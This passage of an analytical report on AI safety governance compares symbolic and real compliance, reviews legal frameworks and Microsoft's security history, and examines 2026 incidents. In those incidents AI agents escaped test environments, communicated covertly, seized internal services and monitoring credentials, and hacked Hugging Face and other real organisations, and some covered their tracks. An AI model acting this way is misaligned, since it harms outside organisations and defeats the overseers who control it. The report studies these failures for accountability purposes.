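| Tools and documents | Teams use fairness tests and documentation routinely, and some employers count documentation in performance reviews | Many tools are too general for the product, and staff fear that forms have become box-ticking |
| Priority | Companies have more formal policies and steering committees | More than 120 studies reported that the work often came second to building and releasing products |

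Comparisons over time are difficult because later studies usually interviewed different people at different companies. Vaast is an exception, having interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023 and heard that AI ethics was now seen as more important. The count of 120 studies also measures how often researchers heard a complaint, not how many companies it is true of. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so researchers know much more about how staff feel than about what their work achieves. Deng and colleagues nonetheless think symbolic compliance may already be emerging, and cite work by Edelman and Waldman as precedent.

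Hardly any of this research is about catastrophic risk or frontier developers. Deng and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the organisations researchers still need to study. Staff who test for dangerous capabilities probably have some advantages over the people in these interviews, because chief executives discuss their subject in public and written thresholds set out when a launch should wait. But they also face launch dates and reorganisations, and their measurement problem is worse. They hope never to see an example of the catastrophes they work on, whereas a fairness team can point to customers a product has already treated badly.

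### Laws that ask for a framework, an auditor or a committee

Lawmakers who want safer AI have to require something they can check, and structures such as frameworks and committees are easy to check. Edelman's evidence suggests a risk that these structures will later count as proof that a company behaved responsibly. The main legal instruments differ in how well they guard against this.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, commits signatories to write a safety framework, assign responsibility for severe risks at each level of the company, including the board, and give those responsible enough resources. A company could do most of this only on paper, but the code also lists signs of a healthy risk culture that are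 harder to fake, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel able to raise concerns, and reporting channels that people use and managers act on. To encourage companies to sign, the European Commission has promised to focus on whether signatories keep to the code, which makes their supervision more predictable.

California's statute requires large frontier developers to describe the internal governance they use to implement their published frameworks. It also prohibits materially false statements about whether they follow those frameworks, and a violation can cost up to $1 million. These rules push companies to follow their policies, but they do less to ensure that following a policy achieves its intended result, because each company writes its own. A developer that finds a promise inconvenient can keep it, break it and risk a fine, or publish a weaker version with its reasons.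 Zhu's comparison of framework versions suggests that companies know about the last option, although many of the changes he counted came before the law took effect.

California also requires these companies to give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers. The company must send the person who made a report monthly updates and pass the reports to its directors at least once a quarter. Employees can therefore get bad news to the directors without going through the chief executive, which few of the ethics staff in the interviews seem to have been able to do. The duty to report critical safety incidents is a weaker version of the privacy laws that exposed leaks by making companies write to each customer. California's incident reports go to a state agency, and the public is due to get only an anonymised summary.

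Illinois added annual independent audits, but their value depends on what the auditors examine. If they compare a company's conduct with its own framework, a company with a modest framework will pass easily. Power's work also suggests that auditors will spend more time checking training records than assessing whether the company's alignment tests are meaningful, because checking records is a task they can finish.

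The accord that Anthropic, OpenAI and four other technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 comes closest to a plain list of structures. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* describes a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it, but it may still have some effect, since OpenAI linked the accord to its agreements with outside assessors, which are much more specific.

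Deng and colleagues suggest that regulators ask for fewer reports and instead have companies explain the trade-offs they made and show what they did about each risk they identified. They also report that companies often appoint staff and write policies when they expect a law, so a legislature can influence them before it has finished drafting. But companies will prepare only a committee if that is all the early drafts require.

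### What the AI Safety Index can grade

Outsiders who grade companies from public documents are in much the same position as Edelman's judges. In the 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute's graders could tell whether a company had published a framework, whether the framework contained thresholds, and whether the company had released test results for a particular model. With more effort, experts can judge whether a published test was any good. But the documents don't show whether anyone read the results before deciding to launch, or what happened to the last employee who objected.

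Whistleblowing policies show the difference. According to the Institute's summer 2025 edition, OpenAI was the only company that had published its policy in full, and it did so after news reports about restrictive terms in its agreements with departing staff. Publication deserves some credit, because employees and journalists can now hold the company to the text. But a grader can't tell from the policy how many people have used it or whether the company acted on their reports. A grader would also learn little about a company that treats its whistleblowers well but publishes nothing.

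The Index is more useful for finding omissions. A company that promised at the Seoul summit to write a framework and still has none has not kept that promise, however good its internal work is. A good grade is harder to interpret, because companies know roughly what the graders look for and can simply publish a missing document. The Institute's warning that commitments are an unreliable proxy for practice applies more to companies in the upper half of its table.

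### Five tests of real orientation

A grader with access to a company's records could ask more revealing questions. The interviews suggest what to look for, because staff repeatedly said their work stopped mattering before a launch, after a reorganisation, or while being passed up to someone senior.

| Test | Evidence that would pass it | How a company could pass it without deserving to |
|---|---|---|
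| A review changed a decision | A launch plan from before the review and a different one after it | The team includes an obvious flaw for the reviewer to remove |
| The change was costly | A missed date, a lost contract or computing power left idle | The model was late anyway, and the company blames safety |
| The company records when someone overrules a reviewer | A signed note with the objection, the decision and the reasons | Managers ask the reviewer to withdraw the objection first |
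| The safeguard survived a reorganisation | The same check still running six months later, with a named owner | The team keeps its name and loses its powers |
| Bad news reached the top unprompted | A report of a fault that the board had not asked about and no journalist had found | Staff pass on small faults and keep back the large ones |

The second test best distinguishes a real orientation from a formal one, because changes that require no sacrifice are weak evidence. If a reviewer asks for clearer warnings in a model's documentation and the company adds them the same afternoon, it has done only what any company would do. But if she asks for a two-week delay while a competitor is about to launch, and the company agrees, that shows safety can override something the company wants. An assessor should ask for the schedule from before the objection to check that the release was actually delayed.

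A company can reasonably overrule a reviewer sometimes, and a reviewer who always got her way would probably have stopped asking for anything difficult. Recording who overruled her matters because it lets directors see how often this happens and check later who was right. If the record is empty, directors need to find out whether nobody has overruled her or nobody has written it down.

The fourth test is slow, but it catches safeguards that depend on one person. When the engineer who built a monitor moves to another team, someone has to take over the alerts, the budget and the authority to stop a run. An assessor would learn more by triggering an alert and seeing who responds than by reading an organisation chart, which will show only that the monitor has an owner.

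Companies find the fifth test the hardest. Outsiders also find it the hardest to apply, because they rarely see what the board sees. California's quarterly reports to directors may help, but people can also hide bad news in a routine report. It is more impressive when a manager calls the chief executive on the day he discovers that his own team's monitor has been failing for weeks.

No company has to pass all five every month. A developer with no serious problems this year may have had no reason to delay a release. But a developer that has released many models and cannot show any costly changes, recorded disagreements or unwelcome news has either been very lucky or built its safety structures for show.

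### Forty approvals in a row

Suppose a developer's review board has approved its last 40 launches without an objection, and that a sound board would object to 10% of the launches proposed at this company. The chance that a sound board would approve 40 in a row is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. A board that approves everything would be certain to produce the same record. Someone who initially thought the two kinds of board equally likely should now be about 98.5% sure that this one approves everything.

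The calculation treats the launches as separate decisions, but they may not be. If the 40 launches were small updates to eight models, and a sound reviewer's view of each update would follow from her view of the model, she made only eight separate decisions. The chance that she would approve all eight is 43%, so a record of only approvals would hardly be suspicious.

A more serious problem is that teams may fix things before the review. An engineer who knows that the board will ask for a connection test runs the test a week earlier, finds an open route and closes it. The board then approves a safe launch. The board has prevented an accident without objecting to anything, and the better its reputation, the fewer objections it needs to make. The chance of 40 approvals from a sound board therefore depends on how many problems teams have already fixed.

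| Problems that teams fix before the review | Launches a sound board would still object to | Chance that it approves 40 in a row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1.5% |
| Half | 5% | 13% |
| Four in five | 2% | 45% |
| Nine in ten | 1% | 67% |

If teams fix four problems in five, the same observer should be only about 69% sure that the board approves everything, not much more than the 50% he started with. He learns very little from counting objections unless he also knows what the launches looked like before they reached the board.

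Any company with a useless board can claim that its teams fix everything beforehand, so an assessor needs evidence that they do. Earlier drafts of the launch documents would show whether teams made changes in the weeks before a review, and why. If an engineer wrote to a colleague that the board would never accept the run without a connection test, the board is influencing decisions even though its minutes show little. Early fixes cannot explain the record if the first and last drafts are identical in all 40 cases.

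The assessor could also give the board a case with a serious mistake planted in it, such as a network labelled "isolated" whose test results show an open route. One senior person who can stop the launch would agree to this beforehand, and no team would have had the chance to fix the mistake. If a sound board would catch nine such mistakes in ten, it would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing three unrelated ones in a row. Three planted mistakes would therefore be better evidence than 40 real approvals, and the company could finish the exercise in a quarter.

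## Microsoft's security programme as a long test

Planting mistakes can test within a few months whether a review board works, but not whether it will still work in twenty years. Microsoft is one of the few software companies with a record of that length. From 2002 it combined specialist hiring, staff training and central review to make its products harder to break into. Security is easier to judge than most AI safety work, because outsiders find flaws in finished software and anyone can count them. But Microsoft is a single case with no comparison group, and much of the evidence comes from the company itself.

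### Gates's memo and the halt in development

In 2001, Code Red, Nimda and other worms (programs that copy themselves between computers) spread through Windows machines around the world. That December, Michael Howard, an engineer who had co-written a book on secure programming, spent two hours explaining security flaws to Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder and chief software architect. Howard recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that Gates had read the book by the following Monday. On 15 January 2002, Gates wrote to every employee that when choosing between adding a feature and fixing a security problem, "we need to choose security".

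Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted this as the company's third security initiative in a year, but thought it more likely to succeed than the others because it came from the top of the company. The Register was more suspicious. Gates had cited a change to Outlook that stopped email viruses as a good example, and The Register replied that Microsoft had made this simple change only after years of public humiliation.

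Microsoft then sent most of its developers on a month-long course in secure programming, and work on its next server system, Windows Server 2003, "all but ground to a halt", according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003). A slide in USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002): “Trustworthy Computing”*, citing the *New York Times*, puts the number of programmers at 7,000. Redmond Channel Partner still called the whole initiative a public relations mea culpa, but Microsoft could probably have got good publicity without nearly stopping work on a major product.

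The company had already tried a less disruptive approach. Lipner, who led much of the security work, explains in CODE Magazine's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner* that a central group trained teams and helped them review code while they built Windows XP. By late 2001 he and his colleagues thought this was not enough. Meanwhile, a team finishing a security-critical part of Microsoft's .NET software had stopped all other work until it was comfortable with the security. The Windows halt applied the same idea to a much larger group.

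There is less public evidence about hiring than about training. Lipner had worked on secure computer systems for decades before he joined Microsoft. Scott Charney, who had run the US Justice Department's computer crime section, arrived in 2002 as chief security strategist. Lambert (2006), in *Security Engineering in Windows Vista*, says he managed an internal team of hackers and security programme managers. These people had an advantage over a nuclear engineer at an AI developer because they had already worked with the kind of system they were now trying to protect.

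### The Security Development Lifecycle

During the 2002 halt, engineers did in a few weeks the security work they should have been doing throughout a project. According to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, Lipner's team got senior leaders to authorise a permanent process in 2004. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes how the company was making this process mandatory for any software that handled personal information, ran in an organisation or connected to a network. Products such as stand-alone games for very young children were exempt.

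Suppose a team is building an email program that shows pictures from incoming messages. The lifecycle would take it through six phases:

1. Requirements. The central security team assigns an adviser, known inside Microsoft as a "security buddy", who stays with the project until release and warns managers if the security work falls behind.
2. Design. The team does threat modelling. It lists what it has to protect (here, the user's files) and every way in (here, a picture from a stranger). For each way in, it asks what an attacker could do and how likely that is, and then chooses a defence. A malformed picture might trick the program into running an attacker's code, so the team decides to give the part that opens pictures as few privileges as possible.
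3. Implementation. Developers follow coding rules, review each other's code and run tools that scan it for common errors. Testers also feed the program large numbers of deliberately broken pictures, a technique called fuzzing.
4. Verification. Once the program is nearly complete, the team holds a "security push", in which it reviews and tests the code again, including old code from earlier versions.
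5. Release. The central team carries out a Final Security Review.
6. Response. When someone finds a flaw after release, staff fix it and work out why the earlier phases missed it.

The final review starts two to six months before the software is finished. The product team fills in a questionnaire, and a member of the central team interviews them. Reviewers recheck bugs that were first recorded as security problems and later judged harmless, which is a good way to catch concerns closed too early. They also test the product against flaws recently found in similar software, and for major releases they try to break into it.

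Lipner and Howard say the review gives managers a picture of how well the product would withstand attack, rather than just a pass or fail. If reviewers find a pattern of flaws, they say, the team should go back to the phase where those flaws were missed. They do not explain what happened when a product's managers wanted to release it despite the review's findings. But the first such review did significantly affect which settings Windows Server 2003 shipped with.

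Engineers covered by the lifecycle also had to take security training every year, typically for half a day. The central team thought live classes worked especially well when a whole team attended just before a security push and used the material immediately. This fits the results from the veterans' hospitals, although Microsoft's evidence is only the opinion of the people who ran the training.

The same people ranked threat modelling as the most valuable part of the process. They rated attempts to break into a nearly finished product much lower. If those attempts revealed many flaws, the earlier work had failed, and fixing only those flaws would leave others in place.

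### Fewer bulletins, and other reasons for them

Microsoft publishes a security bulletin when it fixes flaws in a product. Lipner and Howard compared the bulletins for Windows Server 2003, the first operating system to go through most of the process, with those for its predecessor, Windows 2000. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* gives the totals as 24 for Windows Server 2003 and 62 for Windows 2000. Microsoft had earlier published a count of only the more serious bulletins, and Howard gave a figure for vulnerabilities, rather than bulletins, in a company interview.

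| What Microsoft counted | Windows 2000 | Windows Server 2003 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletins in the year after release | 62 | 24 | 61% |
| Critical or important bulletins in the first 320 days | 40 | 9 | 78% |
| Critical or important vulnerabilities in the first year | Not given | Not given | 63% |

All three show a large improvement, but there are several reasons not to credit all of it to the lifecycle.

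Few organisations ran the new system at first, so attackers and researchers had less reason to study it, and some flaws may have gone unnoticed in the first year. MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (2003) predicted that servers built under the new approach would take several years to make up even half of those in use.

The number of known flaws depends heavily on how hard people look for them. In ynet's *מפעלי תקיפה" במקום האקרים*, Microsoft's David Weston says that reports of flaws in its software rose about ninefold after AI models became much better at finding them, but Windows did not become nine times less secure over that period. In 2003, though, changes in search effort could have moved the count in either direction, because the worms had probably made researchers more interested in Windows.

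Microsoft also decided what to put in a bulletin and how serious to call it. It had no formal severity ratings when it released Windows 2000, so staff rated the Windows 2000 bulletins afterwards. One bulletin can cover several flaws, so bulletins are a rough measure. Turning a feature off by default can make a flaw less severe without removing it. That still protects customers, but it does not show that developers had learned to write safer code.

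The figures for Microsoft's web server are more convincing. Code Red had attacked an earlier version, so people had good reason to examine the new one. In its first two years Microsoft issued a single bulletin for it, about a component that was off by default. The number of bulletins also fell for a database and an email server after their teams held security pushes. Lipner and Howard warned that it was too early for conclusive claims and that their samples were small. The push had missed some flaws, including one that the Blaster worm exploited in August 2003.

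Later evidence is less precise but points the same way. Dark Reading's *Making Windows Secure From The Ground Up* says the initiative at first looked like little more than marketing, but credits the lifecycle with helping to bring critical vulnerabilities to a five-year low in 2011. In Silicon UK's *Microsoft’s Trustworthy Computing*, experts inside and outside the company said in 2012 that Windows had become significantly harder to compromise. The programme probably made Microsoft's products safer, though nobody can say by how much.

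### The 2023 intrusion

In May 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese government began reading the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body that included private experts, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and in need of an overhaul.

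The hackers did not need anyone's password. When a person logs in to a cloud service, an identity system issues a token, a kind of digital pass, and signs it with a secret key. The mail server checks the signature and lets the person in. The hackers had one of Microsoft's signing keys, so they could make their own passes. Several failures allowed this to work:

- The key was seven years old. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021, but staff still replaced keys for consumer accounts by hand. After a large outage linked to that manual process, they stopped replacing the keys altogether, and no alert told them how old the keys were getting.
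- The key opened the wrong doors. It should have worked only for consumer accounts. But Microsoft had put the keys for consumer and business accounts in one shared list, because customers wanted this, and had not properly updated the software that told them apart.
- Microsoft did not notice. State Department staff discovered the intrusion with an alert they had written themselves, using a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium service.
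- Microsoft could not find out how it had lost the key. It investigated 46 theories but did not have the logs to settle the question.

The Board was also troubled by what Microsoft told the public. In September 2023 the company wrote in a blog post that the hackers had most probably taken the key from a file saved after a system crash. It soon realised it had no evidence that any such file contained the key, and in November it admitted to the Board that the post was wrong. It did not correct the post until March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly. In the meantime, customers were deciding how far to trust Microsoft's cloud based on an explanation the company knew was unsupported.

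The Board acknowledged that each of these mistakes might be understandable by itself, but its comparison with competitors is more damaging. After attacks in 2009 showed that hackers were trying to get into identity systems, Google redesigned its own. It replaced keys automatically where it could, and relied as much as possible on tokens that it could check against its record of issued tokens, which would expose a forgery. At least one major cloud provider already used each of the protections the Board recommended.

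The Board inferred Microsoft's culture from these decisions, not from a survey of its engineers, so its account is more reliable on what went wrong than on what most staff believed. It also cited a separate intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in January 2024, in which Russian hackers read company email. TechTarget's *Microsoft SFI progress report elicits cautious optimism* reports that the hackers got in through an old test account without multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password).

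### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft (2023) announced a new programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, and said that its earlier work had "driven an embedded security culture". Five months later the Board concluded the opposite. In *Security above all else* (2024), Microsoft then expanded the initiative and promised to put security ahead of every other feature. In a memo quoted by Unmitigated Risk, the chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff who had to choose between security and another priority to "Do security", which is almost what Gates had written 22 years earlier.

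This time Microsoft changed more of its management structure. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Hires New CISO in Major Security Shakeup* reports that the company had already replaced its chief information security officer with Igor Tsyganskiy, who had joined four months earlier from an investment firm. Microsoft then appointed deputies for areas such as cloud computing, gaming and AI, and created a council to set priorities and review results. Senior leaders were to discuss progress every week and the board of directors every quarter, according to CIO Dive.

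Microsoft now ties part of senior leaders' pay to security milestones, and CIO Dive reports that it has also linked employees' performance reviews to security standards. Ethics staff at other technology companies said they lacked these incentives. To judge how strong the incentives are, outsiders would need to know how much pay is at stake and whether any executive has lost some of it.

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2024) claimed to have dedicated the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the initiative. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) restated this as 34,000 engineers working for 11 months, so the number measures an amount of work rather than the size of a permanent workforce. A press release from Microsoft (2026) raised the figure to 35,000. The company calls this the largest cybersecurity engineering effort in history. *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* accepts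 that the company seems sincere but rejects that description because, unlike in 2002, Microsoft did not stop developing its main products. The Board had suggested that Microsoft consider giving new features a lower priority until it had made substantial improvements.

In its latest progress report, *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), Microsoft says that three objectives have reached their target, three are close and twelve have made significant progress. In April 2025 it described five of 28 objectives as nearly complete and eleven as making significant progress. The number of objectives in these categories rose only from 16 to 18 in fifteen months, but Microsoft may have changed the objectives or made them harder.

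Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) adds that 99.97% of its user-device pairs now have phishing-resistant multifactor authentication, and that it has removed 1.4 million unused apps. Both measures address the kind of neglect that let the Russian hackers in, although the hackers needed only one forgotten account. More than 99% of full-time employees have also completed the compulsory training.

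Geller (2026), in *Accountability, oversight and AI*, reports that Microsoft's leaders believe they are seeing results. But all these figures come from the company, and most measure work done rather than intrusions prevented. Outside events have been less encouraging. In July 2025, hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing product, on servers that customers ran themselves, after the company's first fix proved incomplete.

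### Formality, decay or the move to the cloud

The evidence from the first ten years does not fit the view that the programme was always largely formal. Microsoft halted work on a major product, and costly changes of that kind best distinguish a real orientation from a formal one. Outside experts later agreed that Windows was harder to attack, and a purely formal programme would not have produced that web server's record. People who hold the view can point to the blog post that Microsoft left uncorrected and the security logs it sold as an extra, both of which a company mainly concerned with protecting its customers would probably have handled differently.

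The Board favoured decay as the explanation, writing that Microsoft had "drifted away" from the principles in Gates's memo. Some organisational evidence supports this, since in 2014 Microsoft broke up the group that had run the original programme and moved its people into other divisions. The decision to stop replacing keys also looks like decay, because staff gave up a security practice to avoid another outage. However, Gates had asked for reliable services as well as secure ones, so the managers who made that decision could have quoted the same memo. Because an old key causes no trouble until someone steals it, its risk is easier to overlook than an outage that every customer notices within minutes.

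It is also doubtful that the system that failed had ever been better, as decay would imply. Microsoft designed this consumer identity system more than 20 years before the Board's report and had never automated the replacement of its keys. The lifecycle may have worked well for Windows but never had the same effect on the identity system.

That supports the third explanation, that a programme designed for packaged software did not carry over to cloud services. The lifecycle was organised around a release date, and reviewers examined a stable product some months before customers received it. Engineers change a cloud service constantly while people are using it, so it has no such stable period. Most of the failures in 2023 were in daily operations: an old key, missing logs and a procedure that staff had suspended. A reviewer could have checked all the code without finding any of them. Microsoft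 said in 2023 that the move from packaged software to the cloud required a different approach to security.

The move to the cloud accounts well for where the failures happened, but security must also have lost some priority at Microsoft for them to go unfixed for so long. The lifecycle covered networked software from the start, and threat modelling should find design flaws like the mix-up between consumer and business keys. Google and Amazon also ran cloud services and had protected their identity systems better. Microsoft had 14 years after the 2009 attacks to catch up.

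AI developers have good reason to study the cloud explanation, because their frameworks also concentrate on release. Suppose that in March a review board approves an agent that can only read a company's files. By June, engineers have let it edit those files and given it a password to a second system, each time for a sensible reason and without changing the model. Nobody has broken the release procedure, but employees are now using an agent with access that the board never assessed.

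## What the incidents and pauses of 2026 show

The worst AI incidents of 2026 also happened in tests and training runs inside the companies, outside any release procedure. By then OpenAI and Anthropic both had safety staff, written frameworks and senior people whose job was to review risk, so the incidents are a fair test of what such measures achieve. After the incidents, both companies paused training, held models back and moved staff to safety work.

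### What one case can prove

One case is enough to disprove a general claim. If a company calls its test environments sealed and an agent gets out of one, the company was wrong, however many other agents stayed inside. A well-documented case can also show how an organisation failed, for example that someone received an alert and decided it could wait.

Cases are much weaker evidence of how often things go wrong. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. How alarming that is depends on whether OpenAI ran a thousand tests or ten million. A company that monitors more closely also finds more incidents, so a rival with none to report may just have weaker monitoring. When Anthropic disclosed its own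 incidents nine days after OpenAI, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that two disclosures did not establish an industry pattern, though they showed that the risk was real.

Hindsight distorts these cases too. Anyone who knows the outcome will see each earlier oddity as a warning, but the staff on duty saw it among other alerts, many of which may not have led to an incident.

Most of the facts also come from the companies. Three outsiders spent six days at OpenAI and describe the limits on their work in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, and its response to the incident was out of scope. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They admit that wanting developers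 to keep inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their findings. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but readers mostly have to rely on OpenAI for what its staff did.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. It had set up many of the agents to work alone and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online, as the company explains in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Its staff had three chances to grasp this before the attack:

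- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, as well as cases of agents getting online.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to agents using the message board during a hacking test, and advised that nobody needed to stop the test, according to OpenAI's technical report.
- On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal service, security staff discovered that agents had also taken control of it. They repaired the service, and testing resumed on 7 July.

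The leaders handling the third incident did not know about the message board, although the staff on call had identified it eight days earlier. By 8 July agents were online again. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after another alert. It told Hugging Face that day and disclosed its involvement publicly on 21 July.

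OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals. The staff on call may have stayed calm because signs of hacking look normal during a hacking test, much as eroded O-rings came to look normal at NASA. The July repair was also too narrow. Staff fixed the faults they had found and restarted the tests, and the agents found others within about a day. Microsoft's security team had warned about this kind of repair twenty years earlier.

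A more basic gap was in monitoring. OpenAI had a system that reads a model's step-by-step reasoning for signs of trouble, and used it on many training runs and on most of its employees' work with coding agents. OpenAI did not use the system on these tests, even though it had turned off the models' usual safeguards to measure their capabilities. OpenAI says that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too favorable, because the current system includes improvements based on what the company learned from the incident.

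The test itself was a hazard. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those may have had no solution. Agents worked on them for a very long time and rarely gave up. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. A safety engineer could have asked beforehand what an agent would do with an impossible task and a great deal of time. OpenAI has since begun training its models to stop and report that a task is broken.

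The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. One break-in could therefore have weakened both the barriers to intrusion and the monitoring meant to detect it. OpenAI's technical report concludes that safeguards must be independent of each other, a principle reliability engineers have taught for decades.

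OpenAI's central review is harder to judge because the company's summary of the incident does not identify who approved the tests or who agreed to restart them. OpenAI promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which suggests staff were unsure in July. The Safety Advisory Group may not have considered the run beforehand, since OpenAI's framework concentrates on models it plans to release, and the model that led the attack was not one of them. The group did review the repairs afterwards.

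### A wrong label at Anthropic

In Anthropic's incidents, Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company whose test environment Anthropic was using. Neither company knew, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). While looking for its target, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, it got into a database containing several hundred rows of one organisation's live data.

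A connection test before the first run would probably have caught Anthropic's mistake, which was more elementary than OpenAI's. Anthropic agrees that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the tests live, would have helped. Although OpenAI had more warnings, its fault was harder to catch in advance, because the company had tested its environment and the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about.

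Reading transcripts afterwards is a poor substitute for the connection test. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into a real system. Someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had only a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, and would have had to read about 55,000 to have a 95% chance.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had identified all three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. It told Irregular and the organisations it could reach about them on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. Representative Greg Casar's office complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

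| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and three organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the tests | Not known | Not known |
| Who checked isolation | OpenAI had tested the environment, and security staff repaired it in July | Anthropic and Irregular both missed the open connection |
| How the fault came to light | Hugging Face noticed the attack, and a later alert led OpenAI to its own agents | Anthropic reviewed old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure |
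| From first break-in to discovery | About nine days | About three months |
| From discovery to telling the victims | The same day | Three days, but one was still out of reach on 30 July |
| From discovery to telling the public | One day | Six days |

Both companies told outsiders fairly quickly once they understood what had happened, but they were much worse at finding out. A rule that requires a company to report within days of discovery does little to improve detection, so a developer that monitors its tests poorly can comply and still disclose an attack three months after it happened.

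Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That was reasonable, because the company had given Claude false information and its newest model stopped when it realised that a target was real. But an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and did not stop for that reason. In a later assessment, Anthropic conceded that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe. Anthropic deserves some credit for publicly revising a flattering explanation, given that Microsoft took months to correct its mistaken account of the stolen key.

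### Meta, Australia and 44 earlier incidents

Less is public about the other cases. According to Axios, Meta said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that its models had also hacked real systems during testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so the failure lay in what the model did with it. California also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. If that is right, agents were getting into government systems at least three weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

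The developers had a written description of the danger about two months before the attack. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May, documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Some of the agents had escaped from test environments or tried to cover their tracks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all taken part in the report, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The case fits the argument of Kroll and colleagues that people often know about a danger and fail to act on it.

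METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models, the training data and the staff. Its questions are mostly about why a model misbehaved and how training led to that. An air accident investigator would also ask who decided on 27 June to let the test continue, what that person knew, and whether stopping it would have made trouble for them.

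### What the companies gave up

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had led the attack. In August, as Nolan (2026) reports, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

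Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks in the summer. It also lent 150 product engineers to security work and set new rules for outside testers before it resumed testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. It then delayed its next model from November to January. These steps show how much effort Anthropic is putting in. Mathur reports that some of the staff who moved to safety projects came from the teams that build new models. These are the people a company racing its rivals would least like to spare. They know the systems well, but engineers who have spent years making training faster still need someone to teach them what to look for in safety work.

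Anthropic will also try a 14-day wait after it trains each model that advances the frontier. During the wait, staff can use the model for safety work but not for research into making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

The progress lost to a six-week delay is hard to estimate. METR recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that pace, Anthropic would make about as much progress in six weeks as it made in twelve weeks in 2025. It can therefore delay for six weeks and still move faster than it did then.

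*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that outsiders cannot check the dates either, and that Anthropic alone will decide when its safeguards are ready. The post also gives the best reason to believe the delay was real. On 26 October, before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic listed among the business risks in its prospectus that it had recently put off training a new model for more than a month. Shareholders could have sued over a false statement there, so the prospectus is stronger evidence than Amodei's essay five weeks later.

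Meta also delayed a model, citing safety and security concerns, but a delay is hard to assess without knowing the original release date or what the company did with the extra time.

### The evidence against them

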